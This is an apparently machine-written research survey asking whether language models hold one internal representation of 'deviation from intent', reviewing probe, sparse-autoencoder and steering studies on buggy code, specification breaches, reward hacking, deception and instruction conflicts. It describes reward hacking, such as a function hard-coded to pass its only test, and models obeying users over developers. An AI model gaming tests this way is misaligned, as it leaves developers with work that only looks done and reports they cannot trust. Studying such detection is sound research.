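# Do Language Models Represent Deviation from Intent as a General Concept?

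## What a general representation of broken intent would be, and how to test for one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. It computes long lists of numbers before producing each piece, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Some patterns in the numbers correlate with whether a statement is true, and others with faulty code or cheating on a test.

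A bug in a program, a breach of a specification, a reward hack (a high score on a task's grading measure without the result that the task's designers wanted) and a broken promise look different, but each is a failure only because somebody wanted something else, or had good reason to expect it. A language model might have one internal representation of that common element and use it in all four cases, or it might have separate representations of error, cheating, lying and badness, and no general one. If there is a general representation, we could use it to detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to build a detector for.

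### One function, two verdicts

Take this piece of code:

```python
def f(n):
    if n == 7:
        return 13
```

Suppose a developer asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and supplies one test, that the seventh is 13. The code returns 13 for every input, so it passes the test but is useless otherwise. Most people would call it a cheat. Now suppose the developer had asked for a stub, a placeholder that returns one fixed answer so that work on the rest of the program can continue. The same code would then be right, so a reader can't tell from the code alone which request it was written for.

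*Intent* here means what a particular party wanted or was entitled to expect from an action or output. *Deviation from intent* is a mismatch between the action or output and what that party wanted, whether by mistake or on purpose. If $W_p(c)$ is the set of outputs that party $p$ wants in context $c$, then an output $o$ deviates when $o \notin W_p(c)$. The same output can therefore deviate in one context but not in another.

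The party whose intent counts differs from one kind of failure to the next. For a bug, it is whoever wanted a working program, often the programmer who wrote the bug. For a breach of a specification, it is whoever wrote the instructions. For a reward hack, it is the task's designers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking by the outcome the designers intended, because a hack by definition does well on the measure they wrote down. For a broken promise, it is the promisee, whose entitlement matters more than their desire, because someone who has forgotten a promise can still be entitled to have it kept. Parties can also disagree, so an experimenter has to decide whose intent counts before labelling any examples. If a model rigs a test at a user's request, for instance, it does what the user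 wanted but not what the company that set the test wanted.

Intent is harder to pin down when nobody writes it out. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, took 49 small programming problems, deleted some requirements from the instructions and kept the deleted ones as hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both passed the visible tests more than 92% of the time. Averaged over problems, 54.5% of Claude's passing solutions and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke a hidden requirement. But some of those requirements are impossible to guess. For example, one problem asks for a function that swaps upper and lower case, and the hidden test checks that a string with no letters comes back reversed, which a developer could hardly expect without saying so. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that "intent" in their benchmark is one annotator's judgment. A model cannot represent a deviation from an intent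 that nothing in its input or training reveals, so a fair experiment on a model's internals has to use intent that the model can infer from them.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes vectors of numbers for each token, called *activations*. Much of the research looks at the *residual stream*, which has one vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers read from and write to the residual stream linearly, which is one reason to suspect that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in the space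 of these vectors, along which activations shift as the concept becomes more or less present.

The cheapest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Take $N$ pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, record the activation $h_i^+$ for the text that has it and $h_i^-$ for the text that lacks it, and compute

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right).$$

This is the *difference-in-means* direction. The score of a new activation $h$ is $h \cdot d$, the sum of the products of their matching entries. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) built a direction for shortcut-taking this way from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code, and kept 20 further pairs to check it.

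A *linear probe* computes a similar score, $w \cdot h + b$, but an algorithm chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to separate labelled examples as well as possible. Probes often separate the examples better than plain averages do, but they also pick up any accidental difference that correlates with the label.

Both methods need labels. A *sparse autoencoder* does without them. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation $x$ from a large stock of learned directions, with only a few in use at a time:

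$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ its strength, with ReLU turning negative numbers into zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so most of them stay at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and among the features they could interpret was one for errors in code. (The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, reads an activation as a list of words that the model is disposed to say.)

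*Steering* goes the other way. Researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. The simplest version adds the same amount of a direction $v$ at every token, $h \leftarrow h + s\,v$. Meek and colleagues also use a gentler one, capping, which first computes the projection $p = v \cdot h$ and acts only when $p$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\, p - \tau)\,v.$$

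If $v$ has length 1, the projection afterwards is at most $\tau$, and tokens already below the threshold are unchanged.

Papers usually report a detector's *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank examples in the wrong order, so its scores still carry information. AUROC measures only ranking, so when misbehaviour is rare, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms.

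### An invented example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. All the numbers here are invented. Three pieces of buggy code give the activations (5, 2), (6, 3) and (4, 4), with average (5, 3). Three correct pieces give (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with average (1, 1). The difference-in-means direction is

$$d = (5,3) - (1,1) = (4,2).$$

Six new pieces of code then score as follows.

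| New code | Activation $(x, y)$ | Score $4x + 2y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy A | (3, 3) | 18 |
| Buggy B | (2, 2) | 12 |
| Buggy C | (5, 2) | 24 |
| Correct P | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Correct Q | (3, 1) | 14 |
| Correct R | (0, 0) | 0 |

There are nine ways to pair a buggy piece with a correct one. The buggy piece scores higher in eight of them (the exception is B, which scores lower than Q), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

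The same direction does poorly on promises. Three broken promises have activations (0, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 3), and score 6, 8 and 18. Three kept ones have (4, 0), (5, 1) and (3, 1), and score 16, 22 and 14. The broken promise scores higher in only two of the nine pairs, an AUROC of 0.22. But the direction (0, 1), which scores everything by the second entry alone, works for both code and promises. It scores each new buggy piece of code above each new correct piece, and each broken promise above each kept one. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that this model represents bugs and broken promises in unrelated ways. Subtracting averages on code missed the shared direction because the first entry, which rises with bugs and mostly falls with broken promises, outweighed the second.

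### Five tests

Philosophers have run into a similar problem with belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a pattern inside a model deserves to count as something like a belief, and they require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. Each of these comes in degrees, and they argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Deviation from intent needs a slightly different list:

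1. A detector can read the signal within one kind of failure.
2. The same detector works on other kinds without retraining.
3. The signal changes when the request changes and the output stays fixed (the *intent-flip test*).
4. Steering along the signal's direction changes behaviour in several domains.
5. No rival accounts for the signal: surprise, textual error, general badness, deception or low effort.

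**Reading within one domain.** If a probe can't separate buggy code from correct code using a model's activations, there is no evidence that the model represents the difference. But this test is easy to pass. Activations have thousands of dimensions, which offer so many ways to divide a few hundred examples that a probe can succeed by luck or by detecting a property that merely accompanies bugs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a truth probe that scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had detected a property that accompanies truth in sentences without a "not".

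**Transfer.** A detector for a general representation should work on cases it wasn't trained on, so transfer is the most direct test of the question. However, a detector can transfer without a general representation or fail to transfer despite one. *Rift* (2026) trained deception probes on lies about one subject and tested them on lies about others, and all six cross-subject results were a perfect 1.000. But the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have picked up that surface structure. Transfer is much stronger evidence when the format changes along with the topic.

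Failed transfer is also weaker evidence against a general representation than it looks, as the invented promises show. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same thing in a real model, Llama 3.3 70B. Probes for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well among those domains but badly to sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. Yet a probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist. If so, the question of whether there is one representation or several may have no either-or answer. However, as they note, a probe trained on every domain could be several narrow detectors added together. A stricter method is to train on three kinds of failure and test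 on the fourth.

Bugs and hacks could share a direction just because both involve strange-looking code. An **intent flip** can rule this out by keeping the code the same and changing the request. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides a good template. Someone shares a finished project with a model in identical words each time: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before it changes, to indicate whether the sender wants praise or criticism. A probe reads the activation just before the model replies, and is always tested on phrasings that were absent from its training. A classifier given only which words occurred scored 0.48, no better than chance. The probe on the activations of a small Qwen model scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. Across four models, probes still scored at least 0.90 when both kinds of message contained an explicit request,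 so they were detecting more than the presence of a request.

What Kwon's probe reads is the intent, which is only half of a deviation. There is no output yet for the intent to clash with. The full test crosses two requests with two outputs:

| | General function | Returns 13 for 7 only |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asked for a general solution | as wanted | deviation |
| Developer asked for a stub that answers only for 7 | deviation | as wanted |

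This design is a stricter test than a single flip. A detector whose score is a number for the request plus a number for the code, $a(r) + b(o)$, cannot get both rows right, because the top row requires $b(\text{stub}) > b(\text{general})$ and the bottom row requires the reverse. A linear probe would fail for the same reason on activations that only stored the request and the code separately. If a linear probe succeeds, the model has already computed whether the two match.

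Ying and colleagues ran something close to a flip on lies. When a model is instructed to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", true statements are the ones that go against what the user expects. A probe trained to flag those true statements scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets. This is roughly the score we would expect if the probe had mostly learned literal truth, because it would then flag true statements in datasets where it should flag false ones. Any representation of the user's expectation was weaker than that of literal truth, or at least harder for a probe to find.

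Even a clean pass doesn't rule out the possibility that the signal tracks surprise. A hard-coded answer is less predictable after a request for a general solution than after a request for a stub, so a signal for surprise would also flip between the two.

**Steering.** A probe can read information that the model never uses, so steering is needed to test for use, which most accounts of representation require. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects, however, that building a particular task into the criteria makes the resulting claims less general. That is a good reason to steer in several domains, not just the one the direction came from. The right outcome also depends on the request. If steering away from deviation makes a model write the full Fibonacci function even for the developer who wanted a stub, the direction represents effort or thoroughness and has little to do with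 intent.

A failure to steer is hard to interpret, because a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at controlling the model. At the layer where Kwon's probe worked best, the difference-in-means direction did not steer the model, but a probe's direction at a later layer raised the share of replies that respected a wish for simple recognition from 0.65 to 0.98. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation, which is that steering becomes unreliable when the differences between individual training pairs point in different directions. A training set that pools bugs with broken promises seems likely to have this problem. In the steering experiment by Ying and colleagues, on a smaller Llama model, narrow truth directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly worsened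 it. Successful steering also needs to be compared with steering along random directions, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

**Rivals.** A promising signal is most likely to fail the fifth test, which checks whether it tracks a rival concept instead. Each rival overlaps with deviation from intent in ordinary examples, so the test needs examples where one is present without the other.

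| Rival | Deviation without it | It without deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | an off-by-one error that programmers make all the time | an odd constant that the user asked for |
| Textual error | flawless code for the wrong problem | misspellings that a teacher ordered for an exercise |
| General badness | a kind, accurate reply in the wrong language | a villain's insults in a commissioned play |
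| Deception | an honest mistake | a bluff in a game where everyone expects bluffing |
| Low effort | an elaborate answer to a different question | the stub |

Surprise is easy to measure because the model outputs a probability for every token. Textual error has been tested carefully, but only for grammar. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to ungrammatical sentences, then switched those features off. Their test required this to make ungrammatical sentences more likely, leave the probability of grammatical ones unchanged, and have a larger effect on the ungrammatical ones. Across thirteen grammatical phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in one model (GPT-2, which is small and old) met all three criteria with statistical significance. No feature was common to all the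 phenomena, and many of the candidates seemed to encode general fluency. If a model has no single feature for broken grammar, a single feature for broken intent in general would be a little surprising, though the autoencoders may have missed a grammar feature that exists.

General badness looks to me like the most dangerous of the five.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) showed that 14 models judge a theft, a risky shortcut and a rude remark with much the same machinery. The paper located the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that move a model's moral verdicts, then measured their share of the total effect on moral and other verdicts. The share for moral cases was 1.00 times the share for prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence when the prompt included the word "morally",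 and 0.90 times when it didn't. The same heads also responded when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examines how some models also mix moral with grammatical goodness. A direction common to bugs and broken promises could therefore reflect this general evaluative machinery rather than anything specific to broken intent.

Liga and colleagues also found that the autoencoder features they had first picked out as moral responded mostly to the word "morally". A feature that seems to represent cheating could likewise be a feature for the word "cheat". To guard against this, they put the control cases in the same sentence frame as the cases of interest, and they choose components on one set of examples and test them on another. Both precautions reduce a component's apparent specificity.

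In reward hacking, a direction that appears to represent broken intent might instead represent deception or low effort. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction separated hacking attempts from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. This comparison rules out style but not low effort, because the concept behind the shortcut direction was the pursuit of easy but illegitimate solutions, which combines ease with illegitimacy.

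Passing the fifth test excludes only the rivals that somebody has tried, and the list of possible rivals is open-ended. Meek and colleagues came across another. Their direction for deciding to hack overlapped with their direction for declining to hack (a cosine of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical), and they suspect that both partly mark the moment when the model stops deliberating and acts.

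### The table that a full study would fill in

The first two tests fit into one table for the four kinds of failure. Each row is the kind used for training, each column is the kind used for testing, and each cell would hold an AUROC.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Bug | Specification breach | Reward hack | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug** | | | | |
| **Specification breach** | | | | |
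| **Reward hack** | | | | |
| **Broken promise** | | | | |

The four diagonal cells belong to the first test and the other twelve to the second. High numbers throughout would be a reason to go on to the intent flip, steering and the rivals. High numbers only on the diagonal would favour separate representations, subject to the warning about failed transfer. A block of high numbers for, say, reward hacks and broken promises would suggest something in between, perhaps a representation of dishonesty that excludes honest mistakes.

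No study published by early December 2026 appears to fill in this table for one model with one method. Broken promises are the largest gap. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) judges promise-breaking from models' behaviour and written reasoning, and names probes of their internal representations as a natural next step. The evidence therefore has to come from separate experiments on different models, whose results can't simply be combined. A direction found in Qwen has no meaning in Llama's activation space, and two AUROCs from different test sets can differ just because one set had easier negative examples.

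## Bugs in code: an error feature and probes for faulty programs

Bugs are the easiest kind of failure to study, because a computer can check for most of them. The best-known sign that a language model represents bugs is a sparse autoencoder feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

### The code error feature

They started with a Python function that misspells one of its own variables:

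```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

Calling this function in Python causes an error because `rihgt` has no value. One feature, from the smallest of the three autoencoders (about a million features), was active almost continuously after the misspelt name appeared. It also responded to the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a language with very different syntax. But it was inactive when the misspelling appeared in English directions ("turn rihgt, and walk three more blocks"), so it doesn't detect typos in general.

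The feature responds to coding errors other than typos, too. It was active on `1 / 0` and on a function call to print "hello" −1 times. The texts that activated it also included writes past the end of an array, numbers added to strings, and false assertions such as `1==2`.

The researchers tested whether the feature affects what Claude writes by fixing its strength while the model continued a transcript of a Python session. When the code was correct and the feature was held at three times its usual maximum, Claude invented an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. When the code was misspelt and the feature was held at minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the answer 3, as if the bug weren't there. When the researchers also added the `>>>` marker that prompts for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They describe this last result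 as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

There is a duller reading of some of this. In a transcript of a programming session, a faulty line usually comes shortly before an error message, so the feature might represent the prediction that such a message will follow. That would explain the invented message and the missing one, though the repaired function fits it less easily. (The Jacobian lens, applied to Claude on buggy code, likewise lists the word "ERROR".)

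On either reading, most of these errors have little to do with intent. Python raises an error for `rihgt` and `1 / 0` whatever the developer wanted. It accepts the call with −1, however, and prints nothing. That call looks like a mistake only because hardly anyone would want a message printed −1 times, but a model can learn what callers generally want without reading any particular request.

The English misspelling is the stronger evidence that this feature doesn't represent deviation from intent in general. Whoever wrote "turn rihgt" meant to write "turn right", so a general feature should have been active there, and this one wasn't. Such a feature could exist elsewhere in the model. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent different kinds of error, and they don't claim that this one covers every error in code.

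### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

The DevIntent benchmark collects failures of the opposite sort, where the code runs, passes the test that came with the request, and still isn't what the developer meant. Haing and colleagues define its *intent violation rate* for one problem as

$$\text{IVR} = \frac{\text{solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one}}{\text{solutions that pass the visible test}},$$

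and average it over the problems. In one problem, the models read "Return the unique elements in a list", and the visible test expects `[-2, 4, 6]` from `[-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]`. The deleted requirement was to sort the result. A function that keeps the elements in order of appearance passes the visible test, because that list is already sorted, but it fails a hidden test with an unsorted list. Every solution that passed the visible test, from both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, failed the hidden one.

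The researchers drew five solutions per problem from each model. The violation rate was exactly 0 or 1 on 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Claude, and on 42 of 46 for GPT-4.1. They take this as a sign that the violations are systematic, which seems right, but a rate of 0 doesn't show that a model inferred what the developer wanted. For example, another problem is to find the prime factors of a number, with the same unstated requirement of ascending order. Both models met it every time, because the usual method of factorising produces the factors in that order.

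The overall rates of 54.5% (95% confidence interval 40.4% to 68.1%) and 63.5% (50.0% to 76.5%) are also too imprecise to rank the two models. All the problems are short Python exercises from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data, and a Claude model helped draft some of the hidden tests.

Haing and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, but their materials would suit half of an intent flip because each problem comes with a short request and a full one. The function that leaves its elements unsorted satisfies the short request and violates the full one, so an experimenter could show a model the same function after each request and compare the activations. The code error feature would probably not change, because the function contains nothing that would raise an error in Python.

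### Directions for correct programs

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) look for a signal of whether a program does what its task requires. They define correctness as adherence to a given specification, which they include in the prompt with the code. One task is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list. A wrong solution, written by a language model, starts its loop at position 1 instead of 0, so it adds the odd numbers in odd positions. It runs without an error and looks fine until a reader compares it with the task.

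Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues took many pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, and extracted a direction from the differences between the models' activations on them. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested how often the direction could pick the correct program out of four. Its best accuracy was 41% to 63%, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. The direction also did better than the models' output probabilities and their stated confidence.

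The list example would work well as an intent flip. If the task said "odd positions", the incorrect program would become the correct one and vice versa, so changing one word would produce all four combinations of request and output. But Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues built their direction from pairs that hold the task fixed and vary the code, so a detector could separate correct from incorrect programs without using the task. Because the correct program in each pair was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one was a model's attempt, a direction could do well partly by telling the two styles apart.

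In the follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues removed that difference by making one small change to each of a set of correct programs (turning a plus into a minus, for instance) and keeping the altered programs that failed their tests. They then tested the resulting direction on new pairs of correct and altered programs, and on the original choice among four candidates.

| Benchmark | New altered pairs | Choice among four candidates | Same choice, direction built from the original pairs |
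|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (tasks that use external libraries) | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval (self-contained exercises) | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, a direction that separates programs from their altered copies very well does worse than guessing when used to choose among candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are "not the same property". Accuracy rose to 32.9% when they chose the layer on the benchmark itself, so part of the loss came from reading the wrong layer. Failed transfer is also only weak evidence against a shared representation. Still, if a detector transfers this poorly between two kinds of error on the same Python tasks, we should expect trouble using one direction to detect both bugs and broken promises.

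The altered programs also raise the same problem as the code error feature. The most common change on BigCodeBench was to delete a statement, which can leave a variable without a value. A reader could spot many such faults without seeing the task.

### Crashes, wrong answers and hard tasks

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) separated code that cannot run from code that runs but gives wrong results. They recorded two models' activations during 22,714 attempts at software tasks, in which the model edits a real project over dozens of steps. They trained one probe to predict whether the current version of the code parses, and another to predict whether it passes the task's tests. The probes' AUROCs reached 0.78 and 0.83.

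When the researchers moved the two probes from one benchmark to another, the probe for passing tests lost only a little accuracy, while the probe for parsing fell to near chance. Silva and colleagues attribute this drop to the data, because more than 92% of the versions parse in one benchmark and little more than half do in the other. They trained a separate probe for each property, so the results don't show whether broken syntax and wrong answers share a direction.

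Probes of this kind may also be detecting how hard the task is. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, took activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. A probe could predict from them whether the code would be correct, even after a control for prompt length. There was no output yet that could deviate from the request, so the probe must have been using something else, most likely the model's chances of success. Similarly, on one of Silva and colleagues' benchmarks, a probe could predict slightly better than chance whether the code would pass its tests 50 steps later. Choosing among four programs for the same task avoids this problem, since the difficulty is the same for all four.

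Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, also read activations before the answer begins, in the small model Gemma-2-2b. They report that their best feature for incorrect code predicts errors reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of failures that the feature caught (98.5%) with the share of flagged programs that did fail (70.3%). But if about 70% of all the programs failed, flagging every program would also score about 0.82. The feature's AUROC, which can't be inflated by flagging everything, was only about 0.6.

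The steering results are no better. Steering the model along a feature for correct code fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Steering along a feature chosen for its link to incorrect code made the model repeat the digit 8. Removing the direction for correct code from the model's weights made 83.6% of the previously correct programs fail, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated direction. However, without the direction for correct code, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, so this direction seems to matter for producing code of any kind.

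### Security flaws

A program with a security hole may do everything its developer asked for, but it violates the developer's usually unstated wish that attackers not be able to misuse it.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) trained linear probes on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. The pairs covered four types of weakness, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. Wiryadi then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, all of which developers had fixed by changing a single function. Across five models, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the repaired one in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

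When Wiryadi asked the same models for a verdict, they wrote the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. The probes on their activations did far better, but much of that gap comes from forcing the models to answer yes or no. Wiryadi also let the models reason first and then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The probes still did better in all five models, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

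It is also unclear what such probes detect. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, trained probes on pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. When the two functions in a pair had matching lengths, a probe ranked the vulnerable one higher 78% of the time. A classifier using only weighted word counts from the code did so 64% of the time, so vocabulary accounts for a good part of the result. The probe's signal tracked the code that the repair had added. Repairs often add a check, such as whether an index lies within an array, and the probe may largely detect whether such checks are present.

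That would be useful to detect, but it is a property of the code alone. A teacher who needs a vulnerable function for a security exercise wants the version without the check, and a probe that detects missing checks would still flag it.

### From faulty code to hallucinations

The widest transfer in this research is from code to ordinary prose. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, prefer to say that code doesn't "match intent" rather than that it is buggy, partly because the phrase also applies outside software. In practice, hidden tests define the intent. GPT-4o wrote solutions to programming problems, and stronger models repaired the failed ones with as few edits as possible. Gros and Devanbu labelled the parts the repairs changed as wrong, then trained a probe on the activations of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict those labels.

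Other researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. This suggested to Gros and Devanbu that a probe for faulty code might also work outside code. They tested theirs on 1,200 samples from HaluBench, a collection of hallucinations (plausible but incorrect answers) from several subjects. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.72, although it had never been trained on prose.

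Its probabilities were much less useful than its ranking. Gros and Devanbu measure them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 or 0), and compare this with the score $B_{\text{ref}}$ of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2, \qquad \text{skill} = \frac{B_{\text{ref}} - B}{B_{\text{ref}}}.$$

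A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than that forecaster. The probe reached 0.07 on HaluBench only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities using HaluBench data. It reached 0.19 on lines of code with similar rescaling.

An AUROC of 0.72 across such a gap is the best evidence in this area for a signal that extends beyond code, but it falls well short of showing that the signal represents broken intent. A faulty program and an invented fact are both inaccurate, and a model is probably uncertain when it produces either. A representation of inaccuracy or uncertainty would give the same result, and there is no reason to expect such a representation to respond to a deliberate cheat or a broken promise.

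The transfer within code is another reason for doubt. When Gros and Devanbu trained on three sets of programming problems and tested on the fourth, the AUROC for faulty lines in GPT-4o's code ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 with the same small Qwen model. These figures are for lines and the HaluBench figure is for whole answers, so they aren't strictly comparable. But it would be strange for a general signal to transfer better from code to prose than between sets of Python problems. Some of the 0.72 may come from superficial features of the HaluBench answers, such as length or style.

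### How bugs score on the five tests

Surprise can't explain everything these probes detect. Gros and Devanbu also studied code written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and compared the model's own token probabilities with a probe on its activations. The probabilities identified faulty lines with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the probe. In the even-positions example, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues found that CodeLlama 7B gave the wrong program a higher probability than the right one. Other explanations have received less attention. For instance, these experiments don't compare bugs with cruelty, rudeness, or work that is lazy but correct.

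| Test | Result for bugs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading within one domain | Passed | Probes predict failed tests and faulty lines with AUROCs of up to 0.83. |
| Transfer | Weak | There is some transfer to new security flaws and to hallucinations, but it can fail even between two kinds of faulty Python. |
| Intent flip | Not tested | The experiments compare different programs for one request, and don't put one program under two requests. |
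| Steering | Partial | Claude's feature can invent or remove an error in code. The evidence doesn't extend to other domains. |
| Rivals | Partly excluded | Surprise is too weak an explanation, and the feature in Claude isn't a general typo detector. Difficulty, uncertainty and missing security checks remain possible for several of the probes. |

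## Breaking a stated instruction: signals that depend on what was asked

None of the bug experiments paired the same program with two different requests. This is easy to do with instructions, because the same plain paragraph violates a request for JSON (a structured data format) but satisfies a request for plain English.

Probes in these experiments can detect how likely the model is to comply, what the model is trying to do, or whether a text breaks the instruction. Only the third is deviation from intent, and most of the probes detect something else.

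### Predicting whether the model will comply

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to predict, before a model starts answering, whether it will follow an instruction. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probe's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88. On new types of instruction it was 0.50 to 0.56, little or no better than guessing. Steering along the probe's direction raised success rates only a little, for example from 0.58 to 0.64. The direction depended more on how the prompt was phrased than on how hard the task was.

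This probe measures expected success rather than a violation, as did the probe that predicted correct code before the model had written any. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) likewise predicts success from activations at the end of the prompt.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested what models do when a developer and a user give conflicting instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of such instructions, such as replying in JSON versus replying in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the conversation, and the other in the user's message, and then swapped them. A JSON reply therefore obeys the developer in one version and disobeys the developer in the other. Llama 3.1 8B followed the developer in only 10% of the conflicts.

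A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of two conflicting instructions would be followed, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97. This figure overstates the probe's success, because some instructions are nearly always followed. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, which way round they were and the style of wording reached 0.80. The probe also failed to transfer between categories of instruction. When it was trained on one category and tested on another, mean accuracy was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category.

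Steering worked better here than it did for Heo and colleagues. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts and steered Llama along the average of the four directions. The share of usable replies that obeyed the developer rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. Some of the improvement is an artefact, because the check for present tense also accepted replies in the future tense. The average direction could also be four narrow controls added together, and the researchers didn't test it on a fifth conflict.

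The direction seems to represent which party the model will obey, rather than deviation from intent. Steering the model towards obeying the developer also steers it away from obeying the user, so either way it deviates from what one of them asked for.

### Comparing a text with its request

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) came closer to detecting an actual breach. The paper uses nine tasks, including writing a sentence of a given length, avoiding a given word, and writing a news text on a given topic. It creates failures by swapping responses between requests, so a good 20-word sentence counts as a failure when paired with a request for five words.

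This is close to the full intent-flip design, in which a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the output with the request. The best linear probes were 85% to 95% accurate while the models processed the responses.

A few details make me trust this result less. The paper's example of a failed JSON answer is malformed, and a probe could detect malformed text without information about the request. Probes for character count exceeded 90% accuracy within the first layers, which seems early for a model to have compared the requested length with the actual one. Surprise could also explain the result, since the experiment has no comparison with the models' own token probabilities.

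The probes performed near chance before the response began. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this as evidence that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning, but the design would produce this result even if models did plan. The researchers ran a fixed collection of responses through each model, many of them written by other models or by people. Activations before a response can't depend on which response the researchers are about to attach, so with successes and failures evenly balanced, a probe at that point can only perform at chance. The result therefore doesn't really conflict with that of Heo and colleagues, who predicted what a model would go on to write itself.

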